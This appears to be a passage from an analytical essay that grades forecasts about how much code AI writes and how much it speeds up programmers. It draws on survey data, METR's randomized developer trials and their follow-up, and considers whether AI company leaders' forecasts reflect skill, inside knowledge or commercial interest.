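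Nobody has measured what share of all the world's code AI writes. When the deadline passed, The Information asked Claude to grade its maker's forecast, and Claude gave it an F. It estimated from industry surveys that AI generated about 40 percent of code but only 20 to 25 percent of the code that reached users. JetBrains, which makes programming tools, surveyed more than 15,000 professional developers between May and July 2026. On average, AI agents had written about 47 percent of the developers' code without help, according to ITmedia's *コードの8割をAIに任せる時代に突入？*.

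| Whose code | Around the deadline | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | About 50% | More than 90% (September 2026) |
| Google | 50% | 75% (April 2026) |
| Professional developers in general | 20–25% of code in use | 47% written entirely by agents (mid-2026) |

The forecast was wrong in every row of the table at the deadline. By late 2026 it was right for Anthropic, close to right for Google and still wrong for the profession. It remains wrong for the profession even if code written with AI's assistance is counted. The developers in the JetBrains survey wrote another 38 percent of their code that way and 27 percent by hand. (The three averages add up to 112 because people chose from ranges.) Scaled to 100, the code written by AI or with its assistance comes to 76 percent. JetBrains (2026) puts about 23 percent of developers in a group that still writes roughly three quarters of its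 code by hand.

These averages count every developer equally, however much code each one produces. About 22 percent of those surveyed let agents write more than 80 percent of their code. Suppose agents wrote 90 percent of this group's code, and each member produced eight times as much code as other developers (both figures are invented). Agents would then have written about 73 percent of all the lines, although the average agent-written share per developer is 47 percent.

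Other methods give far lower numbers. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (2026) searched for the signatures that coding agents leave on their work. In March 2026, 6.7 percent of changes to the projects it followed had them, up from 1.6 percent in December. This method misses code that someone pastes in from a chatbot, which carries no signature. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) instead trained software to recognise AI's style, and estimated that AI had written 30.1 percent of American developers' Python functions by December 2024. That was before Amodei spoke, when Claude's share at Anthropic was still in the low single digits.

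Even a correct figure of 90 percent is weak evidence of how much work AI has taken over. If programmers type as much as before and AI adds nine times that amount, AI's share is 90 percent. Anthropic's engineers each contributed more than 45 times as much code a day in the third quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The 10 percent or less that Claude did not write could therefore be up to about four and a half times what an engineer used to produce. Nobody types that much code, and Anthropic explains that the remainder includes code from other automatic tools and that its method misses some of Claude's work.

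Amodei did not expect programmers to lose their jobs at once if the forecast came true. In autumn 2025 he said that if Claude writes 90 percent of the code, "you need just as many software engineers", according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

### Altman's forecast about agents

In January 2025 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that the first AI agents might join the workforce that year and materially change what companies produce. The site *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (AI Forecast Ledger, 2026), which scores prominent predictions, marks both this forecast and Amodei's as missed.

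That verdict is too harsh on the first half of Altman's forecast, at least in programming. *Agentic Much?* (2026) examined 128,018 software projects on the code-sharing site GitHub and found traces of coding agents in 22 to 29 percent of them by February 2026. Most of this adoption happened between March and October 2025, so programmers were giving agents real work in the year Altman named.

The second half of Altman's forecast was mostly wrong. Nine in ten of the executives Yotzov and colleagues surveyed saw no effect of AI on employment or productivity over three years. An agent that fixes bugs at a software company can appear when predicted and still make no difference to a supermarket. Altman, like Amodei, also qualified his forecast with "might".

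### METR's trial

Lines of code are a poor measure of productivity because AI can produce more of them without getting the work done sooner. METR instead measured time in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025). It recruited 16 developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects and had worked on them for five years on average. METR paid them $150 an hour.

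Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and estimated how long each would take with and without AI. Each task was then randomly assigned, with even odds, to allow or forbid AI. METR assigned 25 early tasks differently, which did not affect the result. The developers completed 246 tasks averaging two hours, 136 with AI allowed and 110 without. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of early 2025.

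Becker and colleagues also asked 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts to forecast the result. The machine learning experts were staff at leading AI companies and academics from top computer science departments. All the experts received a detailed description of the study and could earn $50 or $100 for an accurate forecast. The last column below shows what each percentage would mean for a task that takes an hour without AI.

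| Who | Effect of AI on the time taken | A one-hour task would take |
|---|---|---|
| Economists' forecast | 39% less | 37 minutes |
| Machine learning experts' forecast | 38% less | 37 minutes |
| Developers' forecast | 24% less | 46 minutes |
| Developers' estimate afterwards | 20% less | 48 minutes |
| Measured result | 19% more | 71 minutes |

The confidence interval runs from 2 to 39 percent more time, so the slowdown is unlikely to be due to chance. The raw difference was larger, at 34 percent, but the tasks randomly assigned to AI were slightly harder, and the 19 percent estimate corrects for that.

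Knowing how the models work gave the machine learning experts no visible advantage over the economists. The developers, who knew the projects, came closer but still missed by 43 percentage points. They misjudged the effect of AI, but they could tell a long task from a short one, since their estimates of how long each task would take correlated at about 0.6 with the actual times. The trial had no group of ordinary outsiders, so it can't test claim 1, that experts do worse than non-experts.

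### Why everyone expected AI to help

All three groups had seen much the same evidence, and nearly all of it was encouraging. Earlier experiments had found that AI cut programming time by 21 and 56 percent, but they used artificial tasks, such as writing a basic web server from scratch. Studies in real companies had found gains of 14 to 51 percent in measures such as lines of code. Models were also improving quickly on benchmarks. As in DellaVigna and Pope's experiment, averaging the forecasts couldn't remove an error that most forecasters shared.

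METR's trial differed from those studies in ways that made AI less useful. The projects averaged more than a million lines of code and had strict standards, many of them unwritten. The developers already knew the code well, so AI could add little to what they knew, and it slowed them most on the tasks they knew best. They accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions and spent 9 percent of their time checking or cleaning up its output. A model could often write the core of a solution but leave out the tests or documentation that the project required.

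The forecasters had read a description of this. They seem to have given more weight to what the models could do than to how much of the job the models couldn't do. Hinton made the same mistake about radiologists. But ignorance of the job can't explain the developers' error, because they did the job themselves.

More surprisingly, the developers still believed in a speedup after weeks of being slowed down. A developer never does the same task both with and without AI, so they could not compare the two times directly. Some also said that working with AI took less effort, and easy work may feel quick. When they could use AI, the developers wrote 47 percent more code for each hour they had expected a task to take, which may have looked like progress. A laboratory that judged its tools by staff impressions or lines of code could make the same mistake. These experts misjudged their own time, whereas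 Hinds found that experience makes people underestimate how long beginners need.

### The follow-up

METR started a second experiment in August 2025, with better tools. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) published the estimates in February 2026 and warned that they were unreliable.

| Experiment | Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
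|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

A minus sign means that tasks took less time. The estimate for the original developers moved from a slowdown to a speedup of similar size, though the interval still includes no effect. The sign is easy to misread, and *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, wrongly reports that the estimate was essentially unchanged.

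The main problem was that many developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One compared it to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some refused to take part, especially as METR had cut the pay to $50 an hour. Between 30 and 50 percent of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to risk doing without AI.

For example, if a developer has ten one-hour tasks and AI would halve the time for three of them but make no difference to the rest, AI would save 15 percent of the total time. If the developer leaves those three out of the experiment, the measured saving would be zero. METR therefore thinks its estimates are probably too low. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* puts the overall speedup at 6 percent in the raw data and about 20 percent after adjusting for the missing tasks and developers, using assumptions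 that deliberately favour AI.

METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. The gap makes sense if people use AI for many small jobs that were not worth doing before. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier trial, reported the smallest gains. They may have corrected for a common tendency to overestimate the gains from AI, or they may have overcorrected.

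Kwa, a METR researcher, worked backwards from the amount of code Anthropic produces. Its engineers were merging eight times as much as before in the second quarter of 2026. Kwa (2026) uses a standard economic formula in which a researcher's output depends on both code and everything else:

increase in output = (increase in code)^β

Here β is the share of time researchers spent coding before AI, which Kwa takes to be one half. Eight times the code then gives 8^0.5, or about 2.8 times the output, if nothing else gets faster. But AI may use more lines to do the same thing. In the first METR trial, developers with AI wrote about 1.8 times as many lines per completed task, though this estimate has wide uncertainty. Dividing 8 by 1.8 gives about 4.4 times the code, and so about 2.1 times the output. Kwa's own estimate is about 2.5.

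These figures suggest that the forecasts of early 2025 may have come true later in some settings. If AI makes a researcher 2.5 times as productive, the work takes 60 percent less time, which is more than any group predicted for METR's developers. But Anthropic's engineers may gain much more than volunteers on old open-source projects, and Kwa's estimate rests on a formula rather than an experiment. *Vibe Coding* gives another reason for caution. In its data on 22,000 developers, individuals were still producing more with AI by May 2026, but code review time and bug counts had risen several times faster than their output.

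### Skill, inside knowledge and commercial interest

Company leaders differ from other experts in three ways that are easy to confuse. Some have great technical skill, such as Amodei, who led the development of GPT-2 and GPT-3 at OpenAI, whereas Altman is an executive and investor rather than an AI researcher. Both know about models and internal results months before outsiders do, and both sell the products whose progress they forecast. A bold forecast can attract customers, investors and staff even if it turns out wrong.

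The case that the leaders were merely early is strongest at Anthropic. Claude went from writing almost none of the company's code to more than 90 percent in about nineteen months. Amodei missed his latest date by a year at most, while a sceptic who had predicted it would take three years would have been wrong by at least eighteen months. This fits Todd's rule about leaders' six-month promises. Amodei has also been open about his doubts. In the same March 2025 talk, he gave a 70 or 80 percent chance that AI would match Nobel Prize winners in many fields within two to four years, and said that people might spend the next decade laughing at him. In 2026 he told Patel that progress had gone roughly as he expected, within a year or two, but that he might not have foreseen "the specific direction of code".

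The timing of such forecasts is one reason to think they are marketing. Amodei made his a few weeks after Anthropic began offering Claude Code, and the 90 percent figure in the company's filing advertises the same product, as Infobae notes. He also handled the missed deadline badly. In October 2025 he told Marc Benioff, the head of Salesforce, that the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When Benioff asked whether that meant 90 percent of all the company's code, Amodei said it was true "on many teams", but not uniformly. Greenblatt concluded that people should not put much trust in Amodei's offhand statements, even about simple facts. Google's own staff have had similar doubts about its announcements. According to 404 Media's *Google Employees Internally Share Memes About How Its AI Sucks*, they have been sharing jokes about how badly its AI codes.

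Commercial interest explains the October statement better than it explains the forecast. The economists and academics in METR's study had no product to sell and were paid for accuracy, but they also expected far more from early-2025 AI than it delivered, so anyone could sincerely have been too optimistic about programming that spring. By October, however, Amodei could have looked up the right figure, and his first answer was wrong in the direction that suited his company. Anthropic has since been more careful, publishing a figure of 80 percent for merged code in June 2026 and explaining that its leaders' "90% or more" included scripts and experiments.

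Inside knowledge does not seem to have helped Amodei much either. Greenblatt, who did not work at Anthropic, had predicted that Amodei's forecast would not come true on time. In October 2025, he expected it to come true 9 to 15 months after Amodei made it. Greenblatt's estimate was closer than Amodei's, though he had seven more months of evidence.

### How to tell them apart

Leaders' public statements can't separate these explanations, because leaders usually have skill, inside access and a motive to exaggerate. Researchers could test the explanations better by asking staff at several laboratories, and academics with similar publication records, the same questions about each laboratory's next model. Inside knowledge should help people only with their own employer's model, while skill should help with rivals' models too. Researchers could also repeat the questions after each model's release,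 when any advantage from early access should disappear.

Inside knowledge helps mainly with short-range forecasts, like Hassabis's about the Navier-Stokes problem. If laboratory staff were also more accurate about events five years away, technical skill would be a more likely explanation. Forecasts from people who have recently left a laboratory would also help separate skill from inside knowledge, because these people keep their skill while their information goes out of date.

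Researchers could test for commercial bias by comparing people's public forecasts with those they make anonymously for a cash prize. An honest optimist would give the same date both times. But identical answers would not prove that money had no influence, because many staff own shares in their employers and may have persuaded themselves of what they say in public. If they are biased towards their own company, their dates should still be too early for its products but not for its competitors'.

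The LEAP panel already includes people who could take such a test, but only twenty of them work for the five leading companies it lists. Comparing those twenty with twenty academics could reliably detect only a very large difference, of about 0.9 standard deviations or more.
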